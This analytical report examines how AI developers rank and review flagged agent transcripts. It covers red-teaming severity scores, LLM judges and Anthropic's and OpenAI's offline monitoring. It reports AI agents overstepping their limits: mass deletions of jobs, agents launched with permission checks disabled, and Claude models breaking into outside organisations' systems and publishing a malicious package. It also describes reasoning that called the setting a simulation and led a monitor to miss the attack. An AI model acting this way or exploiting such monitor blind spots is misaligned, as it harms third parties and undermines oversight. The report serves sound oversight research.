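A detector may be confident and wrong about a kind of problem absent from its training data. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) studied this with programs that label network traffic as an attack or harmless. Tao and Jiang left one kind of attack out of the training data and allowed reviewers to check 10% of the new cases. The usual review queue starts with the predictions the detector is least sure about, so it can miss new attacks that the detector confidently labels harmless.

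Their method looks for predictions that don't fit those of neighbouring points in the network, allowing for the fact that some machines, such as shared servers, normally differ from their neighbours. It then tests whether these cases deserve a place in the queue:

1. The program proposes replacing up to a third of the queue with unusual cases from outside it.
2. It pairs each proposed case with a case that would lose its place, and reviewers check both cases in a few randomly chosen pairs.
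3. If the results imply at least a 95% chance that the rest of the exchange would correct more errors, the program makes the exchange. If the results are poor or remain unclear, it keeps the original cases.

Of the 1,000 reviews in the budget, the first 25 pairs use 50. The reviewers then check 308 more cases from whichever side won and 642 from the rest of the original queue.

The table compares the method with the usual queue and with Trust Score, an older method that measures how close a case is to known examples of the predicted class.

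| Dataset | Errors corrected, least certain first | Errors corrected, PairAudit | Errors corrected, Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit beat the usual queue on all four datasets. Trust Score did best on two and worst on the other two, and GNNSafe, another method designed for unfamiliar data, did worse than the usual queue on all four. These mixed results make it hard to predict which ranking will handle a change well. New attacks can also take up review time that would have gone to familiar ones. On X-IIoTID, PairAudit corrected 461 more errors on the new attack but 121 fewer on known kinds of traffic.

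The trial in step 2 may be more useful for AI review than the network score, because it can compare any two rankings. Tao and Jiang also ran it on a dataset where the proposed exchange was a bad one, and it rejected the exchange in all 1,800 runs. Reviewers corrected 1,097 errors on average. They would have corrected 1,120 if they had kept the original queue throughout and 863 if they had accepted the exchange untested. Compared with keeping the original queue, the trial therefore led to 23 fewer corrections, while accepting the exchange untested would have led to 257 fewer.

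However, the trial works only if errors are fairly common. In the four main tests, between 9% and 40% of the cases in the usual queue were errors. If 1% of AI transcripts had problems, 25 pairs would contain an average of 0.5 such transcripts, far too few to choose between two rankings. Tao and Jiang also selected their tasks after the fact and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

### Adding up severity, reach and confidence

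Some developers rank findings by a weighted sum of grades, which can give a very different order from expected harm. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, use such a sum in a system for red teaming, which means attacking an AI model to find its weaknesses. One model writes the attacks and another, the judge, grades each failure:

score = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × reach + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × 5 × confidence

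Severity, reach and reproducibility run from 1 to 5, and confidence from 0 to 1. A score of at least 4.2 gets the top priority, P0. The cutoffs for P1 and P2 are 3.2 and 2.0.

Suppose an agent puts the wrong date format in every report it writes. The judge assigns a 100% probability that this is a real failure, and each occurrence does 10 units of harm. The same agent may also have deleted a customer's database. The judge assigns a 40% probability that this was a real failure. If it was, it would recur in 5% of similar tasks and do 10,000 units of harm each time.

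| | Wrong date format | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 5 |
| Reach | 4 | 3 |
| Reproducibility | 5 | 1 |
| Confidence | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Weighted sum | 3.70 (P1) | 3.10 (P2) |
| Expected harm per task | 1 × 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.4 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 200 |

The date format gets the higher priority, although the deletion has 20 times the expected harm. Going from severity 2 to severity 5 adds only 1.05 points to the sum, even if the harm is a thousand times as great. The date format scores 0.8 points higher than the deletion for reproducibility and 0.6 higher for confidence.

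A sum can also rank a finding too high. If severity, reach and reproducibility are all 5, the score is 4.0, enough for P1, even when confidence is zero.

Multiplying the grades still gives the wrong order, with the date format at 2 × 4 × 5 × 1 = 40 and the deletion at 5 × 3 × 1 × 0.4 = 6. Multiplication gives expected harm only if the numbers are real probabilities and amounts, which grades are not. The impact values of 1 to 3 in *Risk Is Not Review Value* have the same weakness, and the paper acknowledges that its score can be read as expected benefit only if such numbers measure real amounts.

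Developers who want to add points can use logarithms, because log(p × h) = log p + log h. If each severity grade means ten times the harm of the grade below, halving the probability should lower the score by about 0.3 of a grade. In the weighted sum, lowering confidence from 1 to 0.5 takes off 0.5 points, which equals 1.4 grades of severity, as if the harm had fallen about 27-fold.

Zhang and colleagues say that their weights represent one possible policy, and they use the scores both to guide a search for weaknesses and to set priorities. Rewarding reproducible failures makes sense in a search for weaknesses, but a review queue that used the same formula would rank minor problems that are certain and frequent above disasters that are uncertain.

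### AI models as judges of severity

Calculating expected harm also requires an estimate of h for every output, and developers increasingly get these estimates from AI models. Models are fairly good at ordering harms that differ clearly. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for robots and other physical agents, two models rated hazards from 1 to 10, and their rankings correlated at 0.94. People agreed with the order in 28 of 30 pairs, but each pair combined hazards from different severity levels, so the result doesn't show how well models order hazards of similar severity.

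High overall agreement can also hide failures on the worst cases. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded what agents did after attackers had planted instructions in material the agents read, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the record). Three leading models graded 188 cases and agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91), and their grades exactly matched those of a rule-based program 86% to 97% of the time.

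But 173 of the 188 cases were at level 0 or level 4, so the agreement mostly shows that the models could tell harmless actions from those that let data reach an outsider. Only three cases were at level 6, and all three models graded each of them 4. If each level stood for ten times the harm of the one below, the models would have underestimated the harm by a factor of 100. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, since a model that recognized 63% of such cases would still miss three in a row about 5% of the time. The failure is still worrying because all three models made the same mistake, so a vote among them would not have corrected it.

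Studies with clinicians include more severe cases, and models miss a substantial share of those too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated chatbots' conduct as having a high potential for harm 106 times. The AI judges caught 82 to 90 of these (77% to 85%). If reviewers read only the cases to which the AI judges gave the highest grade, they would miss the other 16 to 24.

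Models can also give the top grade to too many items. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two models graded the importance of facts that a clinical note should contain. A clinician regraded 20 of these facts, including 7 that the models had called critical, but agreed on only 3 of the 7 and graded the other 4 one level lower. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but too many top grades would leave real emergencies waiting behind less urgent cases if the queue didn't rank items within each grade.

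AI judges are sometimes stricter than clinicians and sometimes more lenient, so developers can't correct for the error with a standard adjustment. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, a panel of models tended to be stricter than clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on 50 answers. *PatientAgentBench* also found that the models and clinicians came within one grade of each other 93% of the time on conversation quality but only 79% of the time on clinical safety, the lowest of six categories.

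Percent agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is when most cases have the same answer. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity grades for 100 counselling dialogues with two experts' verdicts on whether the counsellor's replies were harmful. The model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Most of the dialogues probably contained harmful replies, so a judge that called everything harmful would also have agreed with the experts most of the time. In *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, where older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged harm, kappa was even lower, at about 0.17.

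Sometimes an AI judge ranks errors in the wrong order. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly flagged a contract clause committing the customer for three years. The AI judge failed the agent for not flagging a punctuation error. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students and several models to rate picture descriptions that each contained one deliberate mistake. The students treated a wrong colour as much worse than a wrong age, while GPT-4o rated the two about the same. Nothing serious depended on these mistakes, and the models are now old. Still, the study suggests checking whether a model orders *types* of error as people do, since that is where the raters in *DisaBench* agreed.

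### Getting better severity estimates

One response is to ask for less detail. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has four models grade misconduct from 0 to 5, but its main result is the share of runs graded 3 or higher, because the models use the scale differently. Zhang and colleagues also found yes-or-no verdicts more stable than explanations and scores. Six models reviewed 282 of another model's judgments and agreed with its verdict 98.9% of the time, but no person checked whether the models were right. Yes-or-no verdicts are enough to count violations, but not to choose which ones a person should read first.

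Owiredu-Ashley's rule-based program is a better approach for agents' actions. It looks up whether each tool's effects can be undone, whether they reach other people, and whether they give anyone new access, then works out severity from those facts. It detected the chains of harmful actions that all three models missed, although the same rules defined the right answer. The facts depend on the system. Deleting a file, for example, is irreversible only if no earlier version exists. The program must also be given the attacker's goal and a specific target to look for, so it would miss many harms that nobody anticipated.

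*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight types of error in the work of agents that use patients' records. LLM judges needed to see the record system's responses to detect errors that the final answer could hide, while seeing the agent's reasoning helped little. A monitor that reads only final answers could therefore give a dangerous action a low harm score because the agent's account of it sounds fine.

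### Models' confidence in their own answers

Developers can also ask a model how likely its own answer is to be right and send the least confident answers to reviewers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 of the best models using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 50% confidence scores 0.25. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing.

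A model's stated confidence can be least informative in the cases where reviewers need it most. In one comparison in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The worst failures came when models stated high confidence even though their word probabilities indicated uncertainty.

The error can also differ between groups of users. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and African languages. In English, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. In the African languages, both were very poorly calibrated, and stated confidence was worse, with an expected calibration error of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for the probabilities.

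This would distort a queue that covers several languages. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in all its answers and is right 90% of the time in English but only 50% of the time in an African language. The queue would put the chance of error in the African-language answers at 10% instead of 50%, so its estimate of their expected harm would be five times too low. Reviewers would read too few of these answers, leaving the users who receive them least protected even though their answers are the least reliable. Developers can find such gaps by reviewing a random sample in each language and comparing the error rate with the stated confidence.

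*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may also carry over poorly to specialized subjects. People may trust a precise number too much even when it is right on average. A reviewer who sees "97% confident" may read the answer less carefully, which is another reason to hide the scores during review.

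## Monitoring of company AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own AI agents to write code, run experiments and manage computing jobs, and both have published figures on how they check this work. They rely mainly on offline monitoring, in which monitors check transcripts after an agent has acted and people then read a few of those flagged. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the more detailed account. Anthropic considers offline monitoring suitable for reversible actions and for those that do little harm compared with what the company learns by catching them.

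### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic runs two monitors on most employees' use of agents. A response monitor reads what the agent wrote at a single step, including its written reasoning. A context monitor also reads the material the agent was working from, such as the user's instructions and the results of earlier actions. In April both monitors used Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model than Mythos Preview.

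| Monitor | Type of traffic | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Responses with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% |
| Response | Other responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Context | Steps that take an action, from the most common agent software | 25% |
| Context | Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Context | All traffic | 0.02% |

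The context monitor also reads every step that the response monitor flags.

Auditors would call this stratification, which means dividing a population into groups and sampling more heavily where an error could do more damage. Here the agents that can take actions get the most attention. The 25% rate also reaches more sessions than the figure suggests, because sessions are long. If a session contains ten steps that take an action, there is a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) that the context monitor reads at least one of them.

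The sampling rates are inclusion probabilities, so Anthropic could use them to estimate how common problems are. One confirmed problem in the 0.2% sample would give an estimate of 500 in that type of traffic, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 2,800. But this only works if somebody confirms or rules out every flag in the sample, and Anthropic's next stage discards most flags before a person sees them.

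In April the response monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read, and the context monitor flagged 1%. The context monitor had flagged only 0.3% earlier in the year, but Anthropic then began letting it reason in writing before giving a verdict. The agents' work may have changed in that time, but the threefold rise after a change of method is a good reason not to treat the share of traffic flagged as a rate of misconduct.

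Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safeguards to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The share of sessions affected could be higher, because a long session can contain hundreds of responses. If each session had 200 responses and the cases were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per response would affect about 2% of sessions. The cases probably cluster, so the true share is likely to be lower, but readers can't calculate it from the published rate.

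### From a thousand flags to fifty transcripts

The context monitor flags about 1,000 of every 100,000 steps it reads. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, discarding 95% of these flags and leaving about 50. Another program then summarizes what remains and picks out the most worrying actions, producing around 30 summaries a week for a researcher. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week flagged by the two monitors combined and escalate some of them.

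Some filter of this kind is necessary. Suppose 1,000 flags come in each week and 10 of them are real problems. A researcher who reads 50 flags at random would find one real problem every two weeks on average. If a filter selects 50 flags that include 8 of the 10 real problems, the researcher finds 8 a week. Even with a filter that missed 7 of the 10, the researcher would find 3 a week, six times as many as by reading at random.

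According to Anthropic, the pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took during internal use, and several cases of dishonesty that no one had detected by other means.

The pipeline can miss problems at each stage. If the context monitor flags 90% of the problems it reads, the filter passes 80% of those, and researchers recognize 90% of what reaches them, recall is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 65% for the steps the monitor reads. In traffic that the monitor samples at 0.2%, researchers would recognize about one problem in 800.

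### Five seeded transcripts

Anthropic tested the filter once, by seeding one day's traffic with five transcripts that people had produced in an internal exercise. The filter surfaced four of them.

Four successes in five cases give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 28% to 99% for the filter's true success rate. A filter that missed half of all real problems would still do at least this well 19% of the time. Even five successes in five would have left a wide interval, from 48% to 100%. With 80 successes in 100, the interval would run from 71% to 87%.

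Even that interval assumes that the five transcripts resemble the problems Anthropic is worried about and that each is an independent test, though all five came from a single exercise. The filter also selects the most worrying actions from whatever arrives, so whether a transcript surfaces can depend on how much else arrives that day. The test stopped when a transcript surfaced, so it didn't measure whether the researcher would have recognized the problem.

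The result also goes out of date quickly because Anthropic, by its own account, regularly changes the filter without checking how many real problems the new version screens out. It had not run a similar test on the filter for the response monitor's flags.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report apparently contains a fuller test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, concludes from the figures that the second stage now cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and that in two cases it discards most of the real problems. In April, the second stage discarded 95% of flags, which is a reduction by a factor of 20. If the two figures measure the same thing, the filter has become much stricter, and the estimate of four out of five was probably too favorable for the version in use by the summer.

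### Damage that ranked too low

Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing clusters. The context monitor flagged both incidents, but the filter surfaced neither. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the filter emphasizes high-risk pathways, its term for routes to catastrophe such as sabotaging safety research or copying a model out of the company. The deletions plainly went against what the users wanted, and Anthropic would have liked the filter to surface them.

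Suppose, for example, that the filter passes on 30 flags a week, ranked by expected harm. Forty flags concern odd remarks in an agent's reasoning. Each has an estimated 0.1% chance of revealing a plan that would do 100,000 units of harm, so its expected harm is 100. Another flag concerns a mass deletion that certainly happened and did 50 units of harm. The deletion ranks 41st, so nobody reads about it. If the true chance for each remark is 0.01%, each remark's expected harm is only 10, and the deletion should have ranked first.

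Overestimating the probability that an odd remark reveals a plan fills the queue with such remarks and pushes out cases where harm has already occurred, whereas in the 90-review example at the start, an underestimate kept group C out of the queue. Checking the overrated cases eventually corrects an overestimate, as it did for the tax office, but slowly when the feared event is very rare. By the 3/n rule, researchers would have to read about 3,000 odd remarks without finding a plan before they could rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would take more than a year at 50 transcripts a week.

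Reviewing the first deletion might have led to a fix that prevented the second. The case for leaving the deletions out of review is that the people whose jobs disappeared would soon notice, and reading the transcript would not bring the jobs back, so a researcher's time could be better spent on something that nobody else would ever detect. But the company can't count on every accident having a victim who notices and knows whom to tell.

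Anthropic could avoid the conflict by keeping two lists. Flags about completed damage, such as deleted jobs or overwritten data, could go to the engineers who run the affected system, who could judge them faster. The researchers' 50 places would then be reserved for signs of something worse. Separate lists would also remove the need to decide how many deleted jobs equal a small chance of catastrophe, which no filter can do well.

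Anthropic also prioritises the harms it fears when it follows up on the review. Researchers report strange behaviour on the company's internal messaging system, and staff decide how much effort to spend on it. Staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rarer and have no clear path to a major incident. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these investigations work.

### Whether repetition makes up for misses

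Anthropic doesn't expect its monitoring to catch every harmful act. It argues that a model deliberately pursuing one of the high-risk pathways would probably do so more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it.

Suppose a model has n good opportunities for misconduct and takes each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it misbehaves exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is largest when p = 1/n, where it is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as n grows. So with three or more opportunities, the model is more likely than not to misbehave either never or at least twice, whatever p is.

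The calculation is correct, but much of the probability is for no misconduct at all. When p = 1/n and n is large, the chances are about 37% for no misconduct, 37% for one act and 26% for two or more. Among models that misbehave at all, 58% would therefore do so only once. The argument works well for a model that misbehaves often, but one that misbehaves very rarely will usually do so only once, if at all, which gives the monitors one chance to catch it.

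A weak monitor is more likely to catch misconduct that is repeated, if its misses are independent. With a recall of 28%, it has a 48% chance of catching at least one of two acts and a 96% chance of catching at least one of ten. But some misses are systematic. The filter missed both mass deletions, presumably for the same reason, and would probably have missed a third. Mowshowitz thinks the filter's misses are tolerable if they are more or less random, but a real problem if they follow a pattern. To show which they are, Anthropic would have to report results separately for each kind of misconduct, with enough test cases of each.

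### Agents that nobody was monitoring

The August report also describes what auditors would call a completeness problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off. The monitoring did not cover those agents either, and one deleted a large number of jobs.

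People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from starting without permission checks. A better ranking could not have helped, because the transcripts never entered the review queue.

The August report gave the same sampling rates as the April report, but the context monitor was now a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. By then, about half of the text from the most common agent software was read by this monitor at some point. However, Anthropic applied the 0.02% rate inconsistently and left some non-coding uses out of offline monitoring, though it logged most of them.

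Coverage widened again after the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, which led Anthropic to search roughly 481 million transcripts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It had previously run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from most tests of its models. It has also added a classifier that monitors tests in real time. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

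"Most" leaves some activity unmonitored, and an outsider can't tell how much. Anthropic could look for gaps by comparing the list of monitored sessions with the clusters' records of which accounts started, changed or deleted jobs. This would reveal agent activity that has no matching transcript before anyone noticed the damage.

### OpenAI's alerts

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It aims to monitor every session instead of a sample. The monitor reads everything the agent saw, wrote and did. At the time, it was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model. The company also runs other monitors, including older models, over the same sessions, and sends the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes.

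Tens of millions of sessions produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own.

Sampling error hardly matters at this scale. If the monitor had read 20 million sessions and could recognize every severe case, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such cases below about one in seven million. The main uncertainty is whether the monitor can recognize them, and reading more sessions does not reduce it.

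The employees' reports provide some evidence on this, but less than they appear to. Suppose agents cause 100 problems, of which 30 are obvious and 70 subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 14 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 44%. If employees notice only obvious problems, the monitor will have flagged every case they report and will seem perfect. Even if the reports were a fair sample of all problems, ten reports that the monitor had flagged would establish only that it catches at least about 69% of problems.

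Anthropic's comparable result is less favourable. It collected seven real transcripts in which agents had behaved recklessly or created a security risk, many of which had come to light without the monitors. The current context monitor flagged five, while the earlier version flagged six. In another test set, the current version flagged all the artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour. Seven cases is a small sample, but a monitor that caught 95% of real problems would miss two or more out of seven only about 4% of the time. Real misconduct is therefore probably harder to recognize than artificial misconduct.

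### What outsiders still can't tell

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can assess how well their monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial transcripts of harmful behaviour, but later filters may discard those transcripts before a person sees them. OpenAI compares its monitoring with employees' reports, but the comparison means little if employees notice only obvious cases. As far as GovAI knows, no other AI company has published anything about its offline monitoring.

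GovAI makes five recommendations. The table compares them with what the companies had disclosed.

| What GovAI wants companies to do | Anthropic | OpenAI, in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored, by type of deployment | Sampling rates by type of traffic | 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
| Report the share of artificial attacks that reach human review | Four of five in April, with further results in August | No figure |
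| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No figure in April | No figure |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | No figure in April | More severe cases go to people within 30 minutes |
| Make artificial attacks resemble real ones | Some tests used real incidents | Compared flags with employees' reports |

GovAI's criticism of Anthropic is slightly too strong, because the test with five seeded transcripts did check whether they survived the filter. But the criticism is right in substance, since five transcripts and one day of traffic are too little data for an estimate. Anthropic's August figures appear to go further than this test. If Mowshowitz has read them correctly, the disclosure was useful, because the first stage looked excellent on its own.

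The share that reviewers escalate may be the most neglected of the five. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Specialists with time to read a whole transcript should do much better, but neither company has shown how much better. Measuring this would take little extra work, because seeded transcripts that get through the filter already go to a researcher. The company only has to avoid telling the researcher that they are seeded and record what the researcher decides.

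The delay before a review limits the harm it can prevent. Thirty minutes may be quick enough to stop a long-running job or revoke a leaked password. If researchers read their 50 transcripts once a week, a problem goes unnoticed for three or four days on average. That is acceptable for a flaw in code that nobody has used yet, but too late to prevent a deletion. An average delay would hide this difference, so companies should report delays separately for reversible and irreversible harms.

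### A random share for the researchers

Anthropic randomly samples the transcripts that its monitors read. Researchers read only transcripts from the top of a ranking, so any transcript the filter discards has no chance of human review.

Researchers could check the discarded flags with little effort by reading a random sample. If the filter discards 950 of 1,000 flags each week and researchers read 10 of those 950, they would read 520 in a year. If 2% of the discarded flags are real problems, they would find about 10, and could estimate that the filter discards about 19 real problems a week. They would also learn what kinds of problem it discards. Sampling might have turned up mass deletions, though two deletions among tens of thousands of discarded flags would have been easy to miss.

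The steps that the monitors never flag are harder to test. If 0.1% of the other 99,000 steps contain a problem, there are 99 problems a week, more than researchers could read about even if they did nothing else. Yet they would need to read roughly 3,000 random steps to be 95% sure of finding even one problem. A different, slower monitor could reread a larger random sample and send people what it finds, but it may miss the same problems as the first.

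Anthropic has done something similar to check the monitors it uses in training and the models that grade its safety tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random, by keyword search, or by other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that the monitoring models were tampering with scores. This is good evidence about common problems, but it can't rule out rare ones, and it covers training and tests, not the employees' agents.

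Mowshowitz suggests giving every output, however harmless it looks, a small chance of being checked. He would also have the monitors flag anything they can't make sense of. They now look for a list of specific problems, such as deceiving the user, weakening security or sabotaging the task. The change would help catch new kinds of problems, which are seldom on such a list, but it would also produce many more flags, and reviewers can already read only a small part of them.

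### Fifty a week

OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, almost exactly the number of transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read. If each takes half an hour, that is about 25 hours of work. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that two very large monitoring systems rely on little human reading.

OpenAI's monitor raises an alert whenever a session seems serious enough, so more misconduct means more alerts, and reviewers could fall behind in a bad month. Anthropic's pipeline selects the most worrying cases, so researchers can read about 50 a week even when misconduct increases. This keeps their workload manageable, but a case they would normally have read may be left out when there are more serious ones, and the number they read would not reveal the change. Anthropic could correct for this by also counting how many cases each week exceed a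 fixed level of severity, including those nobody has time to read.

Auditors base the number of items they test on the error they can tolerate and the risk they face. Anthropic's figure stayed at about 50 from April to August, so it seems to depend more on how much researchers have time to review. If it stays there now that monitoring covers more agents, each type of traffic will get a smaller share of the researchers' attention.

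Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, called environments, some of which have flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Automated reviews flag suspect environments, and a person decides whether each flag is correct. According to Anthropic, by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them.

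In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and let those back in only after they were fixed. The decision was disruptive but sound, because holding back an unvetted environment follows the same logic as counting an untestable item as an error in an audit. Using the environment in training because nobody had time to check it would have meant treating it as safe.

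Even with the freeze, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't explain why. People who judge a long series of flags under time pressure may come to expect false alarms, and confirming a flag creates more work than dismissing it. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

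Stricter criteria will make each decision take longer, so Anthropic would need either more reviewers or fewer flags. It could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals without knowing the original decision. If the second reviewer overturned 5 out of 100, the company would know that roughly 5% of its dismissals were wrong, and that any monitor it trained on those decisions was being trained partly on errors.

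## Incidents that Anthropic's searches and monitors missed

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of several outside organizations during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic didn't find out until July. Anthropic had given the models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's monitoring of its employees' agents did not cover these tests.

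### Three incidents, then a fourth

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later, and by the following day it had found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six of those runs, including four attacks on the same company, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

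Mowshowitz took the delay as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice if its models went badly wrong. He overstated the case by treating all 141,006 runs as if they had open internet access, when Anthropic said only that they could have had it. But his doubt is reasonable, since Anthropic usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. Two of these three incidents each occurred in a single, separate run, so a random 10% sample would have missed both with 81% probability.

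The July search was fast because Anthropic had AI agents do it, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set contained a fourth incident, which occurred in January and went unnoticed for about seven months.

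A review process can miss an item because the item ranked too low or was never in the queue. The January incident was never in the queue. Anthropic found it soon after scanning the missing transcripts, so a better risk score would have made no difference in July. A random sample of the 141,006 runs would not have helped either, because the January run could not have been selected.

A record that didn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the test setup would have helped, just as independent records help auditors find missing sales. A log of outgoing network connections would list every run that reached the internet, including those that Anthropic thought were sealed off. The company acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have checked network logs more thoroughly. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked in a letter of September 2 whether anyone had collected such logs and who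 was responsible for reviewing them. He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and a week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth.

### What a search of 481 million transcripts can rule out

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks, other kinds of tests, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in a second pass and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe.

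The result is reassuring only to the extent that the two passes can detect incidents. Finding all four known incidents is like passing a seeded test with four items, and is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 40% to 100%. If there were two more incidents, a search with a 40% success rate would miss both 36% of the time. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like. Misconduct that left no trace of internet access would have stayed among the 472 million transcripts that Claude didn't review.

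Random sampling could not have replaced this search. The four incidents involved seven runs. If each run is one transcript, reviewers would have to read about 167 million randomly chosen transcripts out of 481 million to have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the seven. Anthropic could learn more by planting a hundred varied, realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many remain after each pass.

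Some transcripts may also have been outside the reach of Anthropic's searches. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of the 43 runs. AISI itself reported this in August. Anthropic doesn't mention tests run by outside bodies when it lists the kinds of transcript in its wider search, although the list isn't exhaustive.

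### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed the most serious of the four incidents even if it had checked it. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation.

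Anthropic ran several safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents to see which would have caught them.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions in the attack flagged | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | No figure | Nothing flagged |
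| Auto mode, which checks actions beforehand | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Live monitor for escapes from the test environment | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The offline monitor flagged about half the actions when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results. When it could also read Mythos 5's reasoning, it treated the setting as simulated and the actions as therefore allowed. The 1% flag rate is roughly the share of ordinary internal traffic that the context monitor flagged in April. If the two figures are comparable, the monitor treated this attack as no more suspicious than ordinary traffic. Such a transcript would be in the queue but rank far too low for a person to read it.

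Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not work in every case. The internal research model eventually wrote that it had reached a real company's system, and without those words the monitor flagged nothing. Anthropic could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and keep the flags from both. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also roughly double the amount of text to read and add false alarms, so it may make sense only for agents that could do serious damage.

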